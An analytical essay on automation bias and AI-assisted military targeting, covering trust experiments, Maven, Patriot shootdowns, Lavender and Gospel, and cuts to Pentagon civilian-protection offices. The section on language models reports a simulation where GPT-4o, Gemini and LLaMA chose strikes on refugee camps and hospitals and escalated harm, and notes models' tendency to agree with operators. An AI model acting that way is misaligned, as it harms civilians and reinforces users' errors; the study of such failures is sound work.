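Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, compared human and machine advice. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to judge from features such as wing and tail shape whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. Participants had seven or ten seconds to answer. They then received advice from an AI or a human analyst, either well tested or still in training, and could change their answer. Whether the advice was right varied at random between rounds.

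People changed their answers 23 per cent of the time, far less often than the people Holbrook's robot contradicted. This is partly because the 23 per cent figure includes cases where the advice agreed with them. The well-tested human analyst changed the most minds, but when the advisers were still in training, the AI had more influence than the human.

As participants' experience with AI increased, they became more likely to change an answer on the AI's advice, and then less likely. Horowitz and Kahn measured experience with an index that combined knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and use of it. The estimated chance of changing an answer was 20 per cent at the bottom of the index, peaked at 25 per cent, and fell to 16 per cent at the top. They compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overrate their understanding of it. The estimate for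 the top of the index rests on few people, since only 25 of the 9,000 participants answered both knowledge questions correctly.

The advice was often right, so the share of changed answers that were improvements is a better measure than the number of changes. Among people who had done badly in practice, this share rose from about 50 per cent for those with the least AI background to nearly 70 per cent for those with the most. That background seems to have helped them tell good advice from bad.

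Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 civilians from the original sample who were also young and university-educated. When the AI's advice was wrong, the cadets followed it about 8 per cent of the time and the civilians about 18 per cent, after adjustment for differences such as age and attitudes to AI. The cadets paid more attention to whether an adviser had been tested than to whether it was human.

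Military training may explain the difference, but the experiment cannot establish this because the groups also differed in other ways. The civilians took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when AI was far more familiar. The cadets were also much better at the task, getting 77 per cent of the practice rounds right. The civilians got 52 per cent, which is close to chance, so they had more reason to take advice.

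Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of rounds, which would make aversion a much bigger problem than bias. This figure is probably misleading, because they counted every failure to switch answers after correct advice as a rejection. The number of rounds they analysed roughly equals all the easier rounds with AI advice, so the analysis seems to include rounds in which the AI confirmed an answer that was already correct. A cadet who kept her answer in such a round would count as averse.

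### Trainees who ignored the labels

*Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, by Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, reports a 2024 experiment with 81 Australian officer trainees. The trainees imagined themselves in a shelter 500 metres from a checkpoint, operating a remote gun to protect their colleagues. They watched 12 clips of a person approaching and could shoot with a mouse click, but only after positively identifying hostile intent. Some clips carried labels like those of recognition software, and some of the labels were wrong. Neither the right nor the wrong labels made a statistically significant difference.

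In one set of clips, a person came out of a cabin with a rifle or a camera. Based on the statistical model's estimates for the sharper footage, trainees made the right decision about 93 per cent of the time when the person carried a rifle but only about 30 per cent when it was a camera, so they shot most of the people with cameras. Nobody was threatening the trainees, even in the story, although they may have felt responsible for the colleagues on the screen. They did much better in another set of clips, in which the person carried a gun or a phone.

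Accurate labels should have had plenty of room to help with the cameras. Dobos and colleagues suggest that trainees trusted their own eyes, and that a warning about faulty labels had made them wary of the labels. The warning cannot be the whole explanation, since Holbrook's participants were also told that the robots could be wrong. With only 81 participants, the experiment could also have missed a moderate effect.

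### Israeli personnel and a copy of a real system

The largest experiment with military personnel suggests that they distrust machine advice. *Black Box Warfare* (2026) tested a replica of a decision support system used in military targeting on 2,015 Israeli service members. According to the abstract, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), the participants showed strong algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause heavy collateral damage.

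*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) describes what appears to be the same research, which Shereshevsky carried out with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross. Participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the software. He found no evidence of automation bias, though he stresses that this is a single study.

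This is good evidence that soldiers don't defer to everything a computer tells them. But it compares trust in a machine with trust in a colleague, and people can trust both too much. If soldiers approved 90 per cent of the bad targets a colleague proposed and 80 per cent of those a machine proposed, they would show algorithm aversion while still approving most of the machine's mistakes.

People may also behave differently from how they describe themselves. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a 2025 field study of advice on military dilemmas, participants often doubted that a robot could understand right and wrong, and none reported following its advice blindly. One wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." Someone who holds this view may still trust a computer to tell a truck from a missile launcher, which is the kind of advice a targeting system mostly gives.

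### Why the results differ so much

The differences probably have more to do with what people could check than with how they felt about machines.

| Experiment | Who took part | What they could check | Effect of the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holbrook and colleagues | Students and online adults | Nothing, since the symbol had gone | Reversed 58 to 67% of answers when it disagreed |
| Horowitz and Kahn | Adults in nine countries | A partly hidden aircraft | Some switching, most at middling AI experience |
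| Kahn and colleagues | West Point cadets and civilians | The same | Cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often |
| Dobos and colleagues | Australian officer trainees | Live-looking video | No detectable effect |
| *Black Box Warfare* | Israeli personnel | Supporting details in some versions | Fewer approvals than for human advice |

People deferred to the machine most often when they had only a fading memory to rely on, and least often when they could see the person for themselves. The Israeli experiment fits this pattern less well, but it measured approval of strikes rather than changes to a person's own answer. If the pattern holds in war, a gunner watching a street may ignore a machine's label, while an analyst given a machine translation of a language she cannot read will usually accept it. The planners of the strike on the school in Minab were closer to the analyst's position,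 because they worked from records.

Random advice is the least realistic part of these experiments, since no army would knowingly buy a system that gives it. Researchers use it because they can measure misplaced trust only when the advice is bad. Even a system that is usually right can do no better than chance on an unusual building, and its good record makes its errors harder to catch. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. The experiments may therefore understate the danger, because participants did not use any system long enough for it to establish a good record.

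The experiments also leave out fatigue and routine. A volunteer who weighs a dozen cases carefully may not do so after several hundred, and reports from Gaza describe reviews of machine-generated targets that lasted seconds. Shereshevsky considers the number of targets a more serious danger than automation bias, though he bases that view on legal theory, not on an experiment.

None of these experiments measured errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the machine gave no warning. Staff at Central Command reportedly believed that Maven would flag outdated intelligence, which is an error of this kind.

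### Ways to reduce over-reliance

Explanations are the most popular remedy, but the evidence for them is mixed. In the Israeli research, more detail about the basis for a recommendation closed the gap in approval between strikes recommended by the machine and those recommended by humans. According to the abstract, it also led people to evaluate the recommendations more thoughtfully. But greater approval is an improvement only if the recommendations are sound. Kahn and colleagues warn that explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI.

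Holbrook and colleagues propose making people think before they see the advice, or giving advice only on request. They cite an experiment in which such measures reduced over-reliance on AI, but the participants were planning healthy meals. Their results suggest that forming an opinion first is not enough, because every participant had committed to an answer before the robot spoke. A delay would probably help most if people used it to look at new evidence, such as a recent photograph of the building.

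The West Point results make training look promising, particularly training that teaches people how thoroughly a system has been tested. But *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) examines accidents with cars, airliners and air defences and concludes that automation bias can lead even knowledgeable users into obvious errors. It recommends changes to design and procedure as well as training.

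Another possibility is to add a second reader who judges the target without seeing the machine's answer or the first person's. None of these experiments tested this. General Said recommended a similar role, a dissenter, after the Kabul strike. But a second reader using the same outdated map would probably make the same mistake.

### A calm person with a bad adviser

Removing fear removes one source of error, and adding a trusted machine adds another that affects calm people too. Simple arithmetic shows when the exchange is worthwhile. Let *p* be how often a person alone is wrong, *q* how often the machine is wrong, and *s* the share of disagreements in which the person gives way. If people give way equally often to good and bad advice, then

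error rate with the machine = *p* + *s* × (*q* − *p*)

Machine advice corrects some of a person's errors and causes others in cases the person would have judged correctly alone. The more the person trusts the advice, the closer their error rate moves to the machine's. More trust therefore lowers the error rate if the machine makes fewer errors than the person would alone, and raises it if the machine makes more.

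For Holbrook's students, *p* was 28 per cent, *q* was 50 per cent and *s* was 58 per cent, which gives an error rate of 41 per cent. The actual rate was about 37 per cent, because the students gave way to the machine somewhat less often when they had been right.

If the police officers' figures applied to soldiers, frightened soldiers alone would shoot 18 per cent of harmless people, and calm ones 12 per cent. If calm soldiers then used a machine and gave way to it in 60 per cent of disagreements, their rate would depend on the machine's accuracy. It would fall to about 8 per cent if the machine misclassified 5 per cent of harmless people, and rise to about 23 per cent if it misclassified 30 per cent. If the machine misclassified more than 22 per cent, calm soldiers with it would shoot more harmless people than frightened soldiers without it.

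These figures combine results from different tasks, so they only illustrate the trade-off. They also leave out any effect fear may have on trust. The threat of a shock made military personnel less confident, and Holbrook's participants deferred to the machine more often when they were less confident. So a frightened soldier may defer to a machine more than a calm one would, though none of these experiments tested fear and trust together. With an autonomous weapon, no person is there to disagree with the machine, so the error rate is *q*.

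## Tests of how well machines recognise targets and civilians

Whether trusting a machine reduces a soldier's mistakes depends mainly on how often the machine is wrong. Researchers can choose that error rate in an experiment, but armies rarely publish it for the systems they use. The few public figures for American software are mostly several years old and concern objects such as vehicles and missiles. They do not measure how often a system marks civilians as fighters.

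### Maven's accuracy, and a test with missiles

More than half of Maven's early detections in Somalia were wrong, according to *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Katrina Manson's book on the project. Manson explains in an interview, *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (Hendrix, 2026), that the algorithms assessed each video frame separately, so a label could appear on one frame and vanish on the next. The flickering distracted the special operators, who soon stopped using the software. After a Maven contractor helped them adjust it, they used it during a live raid, where it marked a person hiding in the bushes whom none of the human analysts had noticed.

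A program can be wrong more than half the time and still find people whom analysts miss. Its value also depends on how it displays its results. Maven's users had to choose between a box around a person and a coloured blob over him, and the blob could hide a weapon on his shoulder.

In the best-known comparison with people, made public in 2024, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, while human analysts from the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps managed 84 per cent. The software made about two and a half times as many errors. But *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports a 2022 estimate by the satellite company Maxar that one person would need 85 years to review a single day of its images. If nobody would otherwise have looked at a picture, 60 per cent is a large improvement. The two percentages don't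 show how often Maven labelled something harmless as a target, which matters more to civilians than how many tanks it missed.

Accuracy also falls when conditions change. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson says Maven's algorithms were not adapted to snow or tanks when Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. American staff collected more satellite images and pressed technology companies to retrain the algorithms overnight, and the software began to find tanks in the column heading for Kyiv. An army could not retrain thousands of analysts that quickly. However, a force may attack many targets before anyone has time to correct the software, as the US did on the first day of the war with Iran.

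A much smaller change had a worse effect in a US Air Force test that Major General Daniel Simpson described in 2021 (his remarks are reported in HotHardware's *US Air Force Finds AI Brittle And Not Great At Tactical Targeting*). An experimental program had learned to find a single missile from an oblique angle, and the testers then gave it images of several missiles from almost directly overhead. The program was right about 25 per cent of the time, although its output implied a success rate of 90 per cent, according to *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*.

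The false confidence is more dangerous than the low accuracy. An operator would ignore a program that reported 25 per cent confidence, and Arkin's robot would hold fire, but at a reported 90 per cent the operator might approve the shot and the robot might take it. Engineers can train a program on pictures from more angles, but they cannot collect pictures of every vehicle in every season, position and state of repair, and an enemy will try to look like something the pictures don't include.

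### Newer results, mostly about speed

Image recognition has improved a great deal since these tests, and CSIS writes that Maven's performance has improved dramatically since 2024. CSIS's evidence is about productivity. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people using Maven matched the output of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 people from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. An official told Manson that computer vision had made targeting ten times faster and that language models had made it another five times faster. CSIS concludes that Maven can speed up decisions without sacrificing analytical rigour, but it gives no error rates.

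The Air Force's trials in 2025 also focused on speed. Breaking Defense (2025) reports that software produced attack plans about 400 times faster than people did, but that not all of the plans were workable. TWZ's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* reports that the algorithms could propose bad or nonsensical options, so people had to supervise them.

In Maven, analysts are supposed to check the algorithm's labels. One officer described the work to Manson as quickly agreeing with the algorithm again and again: "Accept. Accept. Accept." He may have been right each time, but to know whether this check removes errors, somebody would have to record how often analysts reject labels and how often they should have.

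Recognising targets on board a drone, without an analyst, is harder. Manson reports that this has not worked on the small autonomous drones that the US is developing for a possible war with China. In 2025 developers showed the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff that Maven's algorithms could sometimes recognise a Chinese destroyer. Spray on a camera lens could make the software lose track of a ship.

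Officials told Manson that they would accept more errors at sea than in a city, because a miss at sea hits water instead of civilians. The setting does matter, but the officials also assume that merchant ships and small boats would have had time to leave. Planners in Mosul made a similar assumption about families hiding indoors.

### Why a tank is easier to recognise than a fighter

A tank looks the same whatever its crew intends to do. Engineers can photograph thousands of tanks, have people check the labels, and test a recognition program on pictures it was not trained on. If they doubt a result, someone can usually look at the vehicle again.

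A fighter without a uniform may look like anyone else, so software must infer his status from indirect evidence. In Airwars's fictional strike, about 30 per cent of the suspect's Facebook connections belong to the enemy army, he has called its members six times in two weeks, and cameras have recorded him near one of its bases three times. A baker who delivers bread to the base could produce the same data. Later, software labels four people loading trucks as military-aged males because of their size and gait. This label is a guess about their age and sex and does not show that they are fighting. Airwars warns that models that score people this way often classify civilians as combatants.

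The error rate of such a model is also harder to measure. Evaluators need a set of people whose true status they know, and they may have to take it from the same intelligence that trained the model. If an informer has falsely named a teacher as a fighter, a model that also marks her as a fighter will be scored as correct. In the war against ISIS, the US military sometimes left civilians in its records as dead fighters because nobody had visited the site. A model tested against those records would seem more accurate than it was.

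The same applies to buildings. One database listed the Minab school as part of a naval base. A classifier trained on labels from that database would repeat the error, and a test against the same database would count the answer as correct.

This problem is older than AI. In Afghanistan in 2001, the battery ran out in a device that American forces were using to call in a strike. When they switched it back on, it had replaced the enemy's coordinates with its own, Manson told Hendrix, and the weapon hit the Americans. More accurate guidance would not have helped them, because the coordinates were wrong.

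Proportionality is harder still to test. Investigators who count the dead can compare a predicted toll with the real one, but they have no correct answer against which to check a program's judgement that a toll would be excessive. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that if armies automate these assessments, the senior people responsible must understand how accurate they are. They can learn this about the casualty estimate, but the legal judgement has no accuracy rate in the same sense.

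### How a system that is 99 per cent accurate can list mostly civilians

A system with perfect records can still make mistakes because civilians vastly outnumber fighters. Suppose a region has 1,000,000 adults, of whom 1 per cent are fighters. A system identifies 95 per cent of the fighters and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the civilians.

- Of the 10,000 fighters, it lists 9,500.
- Of the 990,000 civilians, it lists 9,900.

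Civilians therefore make up 51 per cent of the 19,400 people on the list. Yet the system has classified 989,600 of the 1,000,000 adults correctly, so its manufacturer could truthfully advertise 99 per cent accuracy.

In general, if *b* is the share of adults who are fighters, *s* the share of fighters whom the system catches, and *f* the share of civilians whom it wrongly flags, then

share of the list who are fighters = *bs* / (*bs* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

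With *s* at 95 per cent and *f* at 1 per cent, the result depends on where an army uses the system:

| Fighters among 1,000,000 adults | Fighters listed | Civilians listed | Share of the list who are fighters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 950 | 9,990 | 9% |
| 1% | 9,500 | 9,900 | 49% |
| 10% | 95,000 | 9,000 | 91% |
| 50% | 475,000 | 5,000 | 99% |

If a developer tested this system on a front line where half the people were soldiers, its list of targets would be very accurate. The same software would produce a very inaccurate list in a city, where soldiers make up a much smaller share of the people. This effect is another reason tanks are easier to identify correctly, because most of the large tracked objects in a column of military vehicles on the road to Kyiv were targets.

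Even if the system found all 10,000 fighters, half the names on the list would still belong to civilians. For fighters to make up 90 per cent of the list, the system could wrongly flag only about one civilian in 940.

A second check helps a great deal if its errors are independent of the first's. If an equally accurate method used different evidence to check everyone on the list, it would keep about 9,025 fighters and only 99 civilians. But two checks often share a source of error. If a civilian lives beside a military base, both his phone and the street cameras will place him near it, and the second check will wrongly keep him on the list.

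Reported error rates are hard to compare because they can be percentages of different groups. In this example, wrongly listing 1 per cent of all civilians makes half the list wrong. The error rate of about 10 per cent reported for Lavender, an Israeli system that listed suspected fighters in Gaza, appears to be a percentage of the people on the list.

### Language models that chose refugee camps and hospitals

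In these examples, a system misidentifies a civilian as a fighter. A language model that plans attacks can make a different error, proposing a target it has itself described as civilian. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, tested three general-purpose models for this second error: OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Meta's LLaMA 3.1.

Each simulation put six fictional countries, all played by the same model, in an air crisis. On each of 14 turns, every country chose up to three actions from a list of 30 and gave its reasons. Half of the listed actions were strikes: five on military targets, five on "dual-use" targets such as bridges and power stations, and five on civilian targets such as a refugee camp, a hospital and a religious gathering. Drinkall ran the simulation 30 times with each model, setting the crisis in the South China Sea, Eastern Europe or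 the Middle East.

| Model | Runs with at least one strike on a civilian target | Civilian targets struck per run | Dual-use targets struck per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1 | about two thirds | 3.47 | 17.43 |
| GPT-4o | about a third | 1.50 | 16.83 |
| Gemini 2.5 | about a sixth | 0.90 | 14.77 |

LLaMA chose civilian targets significantly more often than Gemini, while GPT-4o's rate was too uncertain to distinguish from either. The region made no clear difference to these rates.

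The share of runs with a strike on civilians makes the models look worse than their individual choices do, because each run involved many choices. If all six countries used every action, they made 252 choices in a run. Random choices would have produced 42 strikes on civilian targets, so even LLaMA mostly avoided them. But the targets were plainly labelled, and a general who knowingly ordered an attack on a refugee camp once in every few hundred decisions would be a war criminal.

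Drinkall also gave each civilian or dual-use strike a harm score, based on the average deaths in three real attacks of that kind. The mean score rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five, so the models chose more harmful targets as the crisis went on. This is evidence against the claim that machines will show restraint because they feel no anger or fear. Language models learn from human writing, much of it about wars that escalated, and can reproduce that escalation whether or not they feel anything.

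The simulation is weak evidence about real wars. Drinkall acknowledges that the list of options, half of which were strikes, may have encouraged aggression, and he did not have people play the same game for comparison. The models were general-purpose, are now well behind the best available, and had not been adapted for military use. The US also uses language models differently. Manson says that in the war with Iran they sped up decisions about targets but did not find targets in images.

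In that role, a language model may pose a subtler risk than choosing a hospital as a target, because Manson notes that such models tend to give answers that agree with the person asking. Operators north of Raqqa mistook bags of cotton for explosives, and a model that agreed with them would have strengthened their confirmation bias.

The two kinds of error also differ in law. An officer who relies on software that has mistaken a civilian for a fighter has probably made an honest mistake. That defence is not available to an officer who approves a strike on a known refugee camp, even if software generated the target.

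### Software that looks for civilians

Maven's object recognition draws operators' attention to possible targets, and Lewis and Ilachinski point out that similar software could alert them to what they should avoid. They considered 33 types of AI application and recommended that governments start with four kinds of warning.

| Warning | How it would work | Harm it could prevent | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
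| People entering the area | Software watches the surroundings while the crew watches the target | Unanticipated presence | Cameras do not show people who are already indoors |
| Changes since the harm estimate | Software compares the images behind the estimate with recent ones | Unanticipated presence | Somebody has to take a recent image |
| A swapped vehicle | Software checks whether the vehicle on the screen is still the one the crew was following | Misassociation | The crew may have followed the wrong vehicle from the start |
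| Protected symbols | Software looks for emblems such as a red cross or red crescent | Misidentification of hospitals and ambulances | Many protected buildings have no emblem |

The second warning could help even when the civilians are out of sight. Extra cars beside a house may mean more families are sheltering inside, and a crew concentrating on the house may not notice the cars. The fourth warning would not settle whether an attack is lawful, because a hospital can lose its protection and an enemy can paint a red cross on an arms depot. Lewis and Ilachinski treat it as a backup in case the attackers have missed an emblem.

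Software that warns crews about civilians can be useful with error rates that would be unacceptable in software that selects targets, because a false warning delays the crew, while wrongly selecting a civilian as a target may kill him. Suppose that a force plans 1,000 strikes and that civilians are unexpectedly present at 50 of them. The warning software detects them in 40 of these cases and raises a false alarm in 95 of the other 950. Only about 30 per cent of its warnings are correct, but the force can use them to avoid harming civilians in up to 40 strikes, with unnecessary delays to 95 others.

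Some delays do harm, particularly when troops are under fire. Crews may also begin to ignore a system that is wrong seven times out of ten, as commanders reportedly ignored the alerts about old intelligence on Iran. Its designers would therefore have to keep the rate of false alarms low.

One person who worked on Maven told Manson that an algorithm would never have fired in a friendly-fire incident he had witnessed in 2011, and that "the machine can't be worse than a human". But Maven scored 60 per cent and the analysts 84 per cent, so a machine can do worse than people. A Google engineer who opposed the project complained to Manson that people say AI will save lives without specifying how. Lewis and Ilachinski do specify how. Each warning they propose addresses a cause of harm that they have found repeatedly in real strikes, but they have no measurements of how the warnings would affect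 casualties.

The only field trials they mention took place in Australia, where the armed forces tested software that recognises protected symbols. They write that the experiments showed the software was useful, but they give no results, so we do not know how often it missed a faded or partly hidden emblem or reported one that was not there.

### Why armies have not asked for these tools

Lewis and Ilachinski wrote in 2022 that they did not see militaries widely seeking capabilities in order to protect civilians. Armies bought precision-guided bombs to hit military targets more effectively, though they often cite these bombs as protection for civilians. An army that buys only for effectiveness has less reason to pay for a tool that mainly leads to cancelled strikes.

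Later that year the Pentagon adopted the Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan, which could have created the missing demand. The plan followed press reports on mistaken air strikes in Afghanistan and Syria. According to Just Security, it required teams at the major commands to assess civilian harm and analyse where civilians lived and what they depended on. It also set up a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence to support them. Allam (2026), in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*, reports that the plan called for mapping the presence of civilians in real time.

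The centre built a tool on top of Maven to give commanders a fuller picture of the civilian environment, and a prototype AI assistant to help staff analyse data on that environment during operations. In an Army exercise, the assistant cut the time needed to produce civilian assessments by 97 per cent, and several more units asked for access, according to The Intercept's *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026). A defence official said the Maven tool provided a better layer of protection.

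Of the tools the US military has described, these two come closest to fielded AI for protecting civilians. Both help staff to understand an area, which is a different task from warning a crew that a child has walked into view. The 97 per cent figure measures speed, and a faster assessment protects civilians if it is accurate and commanders read it. The exercise result does not show that either condition was met.

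### The cuts to the Pentagon's civilian-protection offices

The Pentagon dismantled most of the programme around these tools before they could spread. The centre went from 40 staff in January 2025 to nine by the end of that year, and two officials told The Intercept in July 2026 that it still had nine. The team at Central Command, which ran the war with Iran, fell from ten people to one.

The Pentagon's internal watchdog, the DoD Inspector General (2026), found that the programme had been making progress until February 2025. By then the Pentagon had mostly completed seven of the plan's eleven objectives and partly completed the other four. Two senior officials then proposed major changes. The Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, had still not announced a decision in April 2026, but the department's offices had already ended funding, reassigned staff and stopped holding steering committee meetings.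 Rose and Allam (2026), in *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway*, report that Hegseth acted against the advice of senior officers.

One of the losses was a database of civilian harm that had been on track for first use in October 2025. It could have shown which causes recurred and whether a new tool reduced them. In May 2026 the head of Central Command said he knew of one active investigation into civilian casualties, after his forces had used 13,629 munitions. One investigation is not enough to measure the error rate of targeting software in a war.

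The programme had problems before the cuts. The Inspector General describes slow hiring, missed deadlines and weak oversight, and the steering committee did not decide which offices were responsible for each action until December 2024. Current and former officials told Allam that the programme's policies would almost certainly have reduced harm over the following year. They may be right, but the centre had little time to prove its value. One defence official told The Intercept that Hegseth's staff would have sidelined even a fully funded centre.

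Federal law still requires a policy on civilian casualties, and the Inspector General warned that the Pentagon may be violating that law. The official responsible for policy did not agree that the department needed a plan to ensure compliance. The Pentagon had asked Congress for a repeal in May 2025, according to Army Times' *Congress clashes with Pentagon over civilian harm reduction program*. Adam Smith, the senior Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee, told the Army's leaders that they were breaking the law.

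In August 2026, Rose and Allam reported that criticism might lead to the cuts being partly reversed. The following month, allied governments met at NATO headquarters to discuss protecting civilians in war. The United States had co-founded the group but sent no delegation, according to *US absent as western powers meet on wartime protections for civilians* (Allam and Rose, 2026).

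## Automated targeting in use, from Patriot to Gaza

Armies seldom publish how often their targeting software is wrong, but they usually hold an inquiry when it kills their own people. The best-documented failures are therefore those of Patriot, an American air-defence system that shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The three people killed were airmen, not civilians, but both shootdowns began with the software misidentifying the aircraft.

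### Patriot in 2003

Patriot's computer classifies objects on its radar by how they fly and whether they answer an electronic identification friend or foe (IFF) query. Operators have a substantial part in each engagement in semi-automatic mode but little to do in automatic mode. In a 2017 essay for the think tank CNAS, the Army psychologist John Hawley describes Patriot as one of the first American systems to use "lethal autonomy" in combat.

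Early on 23 March 2003, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot battery was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles, and its computer classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The programmers had based the classification criteria on the many such missiles available worldwide, not on the threat from Iraq, and an aircraft beginning its descent could meet those criteria. The Tornado did not answer the battery's identification friend or foe (IFF) signal, most likely because of a power failure that its cockpit did not display. The battery did not have the codes loaded for a simpler form of IFF that all coalition aircraft used. Its crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing both men in the Tornado.

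The British Ministry of Defence's summary, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), found that the Patriot crew had followed their rules of engagement. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed. But the US Army had trained them to "react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system". Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach their headquarters only through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air picture.

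On 2 April, two US Navy F/A-18s were returning from a bombing mission over Baghdad. CNA reports that an early-warning aircraft had identified them as friendly, but that the Patriot system did not match this identification to its own track. The system classified the leading jet as a ballistic missile heading for the area it was defending. An operator switched the firing units to operating mode without examining the track, and the system launched automatically a few seconds later, killing the pilot. As on the Vincennes, the person who needed the correct information did not use it, although it was available.

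### What the Patriot reviews concluded

Tests before the war had revealed the misclassification problem, but developers had not fully fixed it and the Army had not taught crews about it, according to Hawley's *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007). He calls the underlying fault "undisciplined automation", meaning that designers automated what they could and left the remaining tasks to the operators without working out whether people could do them. The Army then put inexperienced soldiers in key positions and drilled them in routines. Its own board of inquiry called the system "too lethal" for crews "trained to such a limited standard". An Army briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) adds that officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and that some of the skills they needed to follow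 other air traffic had weakened.

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, concluded that Patriot, a largely automatic system built to counter heavy missile attacks, was a poor match for the war in Iraq. Patriot batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles during the main fighting, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. Two of the 11 engagements by American batteries, or 18 per cent, were mistaken launches against friendly aircraft. That is only one mistake per 20,500 sorties, but it is a large share of engagements because real targets were rare, as with a list of suspected fighters in a city.

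The board recommended giving operators more oversight and control. The operator who switched the system on before it hit the F/A-18 already had control, so the change would help only if operators also had better information and habitually checked it.

The Tornado case partly supports Arkin's argument about self-protection. An unmanned battery could have risked destruction by waiting for the aircraft to change course. But the Army would still want to protect an expensive radar and the troops who depended on it, so it might well give an unmanned battery the same orders to fire early.

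The board also judged Patriot a substantial success against missiles. Eight of its nine engagements succeeded, the ninth probably did, and none of the missiles it engaged caused damage or deaths among coalition forces. This is some of the best published evidence that automated targeting can save lives, though it concerns a defensive weapon whose intended targets had nobody on board.

### What Gospel and Lavender reportedly do

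Israel's systems in Gaza raise a different problem because they help officers choose which people and buildings to attack in a crowded territory. Israel began its war there after Hamas and allied groups attacked southern Israel on 7 October 2023. No outside body has inspected the software, and much of the public account of it comes from anonymous officers who spoke to the journalist Yuval Abraham.

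Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, mainly proposes buildings and other structures as targets. RUSI's *Israel's Targeting AI* describes a targeting directorate of hundreds of soldiers and analysts who combine drone footage, intercepted communications and other surveillance. Gospel reportedly uses this material to propose militants' locations for attack and to estimate how many civilians would die. An analyst confirms the target before it goes to a commander. According to the Brussels research institute GRIP (2025), the system produces up to 100 targets a day, whereas human analysts used to identify about 50 a year.

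Fortune (2024) reports that Lavender gives residents of Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they are to be militants. In *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), six intelligence officers who had used AI to generate targets in the war said that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected members, many of them junior, of the armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. A third program, "Where's Daddy?", alerted officers when a marked man entered his family home.

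The army approved wide use of Lavender's lists about two weeks into the war, after staff checked a sample of several hundred names and found about 90 per cent of them correct. One officer told Abraham that he usually spent about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. That check could catch a woman carrying a fighter's phone, but not a wrongly marked man. The officers said the system had wrongly marked police officers, civil defence workers, relatives of militants, and men who shared a militant's name.

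If 10 per cent of the 37,000 names were wrong, about 3,700 people were on the list by mistake. The officers did not say how many of the 37,000 the army attacked, so 3,700 is not a death toll. The sample was also checked for links to Hamas, a looser standard than being a fighter.

Two of the officers said that in the first weeks the army allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior fighter. For a senior commander, they said, it had approved strikes expected to kill more than 100 civilians. The New York Times gave these claims partly independent support in December 2024, when it reported that an order issued on 7 October 2023 had let mid-ranking officers approve strikes that endangered up to 20 civilians.

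### What the Israeli military says

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) dispute much of this account in a reply to the Guardian, which alongside Abraham reported on Lavender, and in a later statement on data technologies.

| | Officers who spoke to Abraham | IDF |
|---|---|---|
| What Lavender is | An AI system that marked suspected fighters as targets | "Simply a database" that cross-references intelligence, and not a list of people eligible for attack |
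| Human review | Often about 20 seconds per name | An analyst must verify each target independently, and an authorised officer must approve it |
| Civilian deaths | Fixed limits according to the target's rank | An individual assessment for each strike |
| Strikes on homes | The first option, usually at night | No policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes |

The two accounts conflict on what Lavender is. The IDF say they use no AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. But both accounts of human review could be true, because the statement on data technologies describes what the IDF's regulations require, while the officers describe what they did in the first weeks of a war. An analyst can carry out a required review in 20 seconds, and a commander can sign an individual assessment that only applies a general limit.

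Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) notes that the IDF do not appear to deny that technology has helped them produce targets on a large scale. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* finds that the evidence suggests the IDF use AI more for speed than for accuracy, but adds that nobody can fully assess the reports unless the IDF give outsiders access to their systems. Records of how long each review took and how often analysts rejected a name would settle much of the argument.

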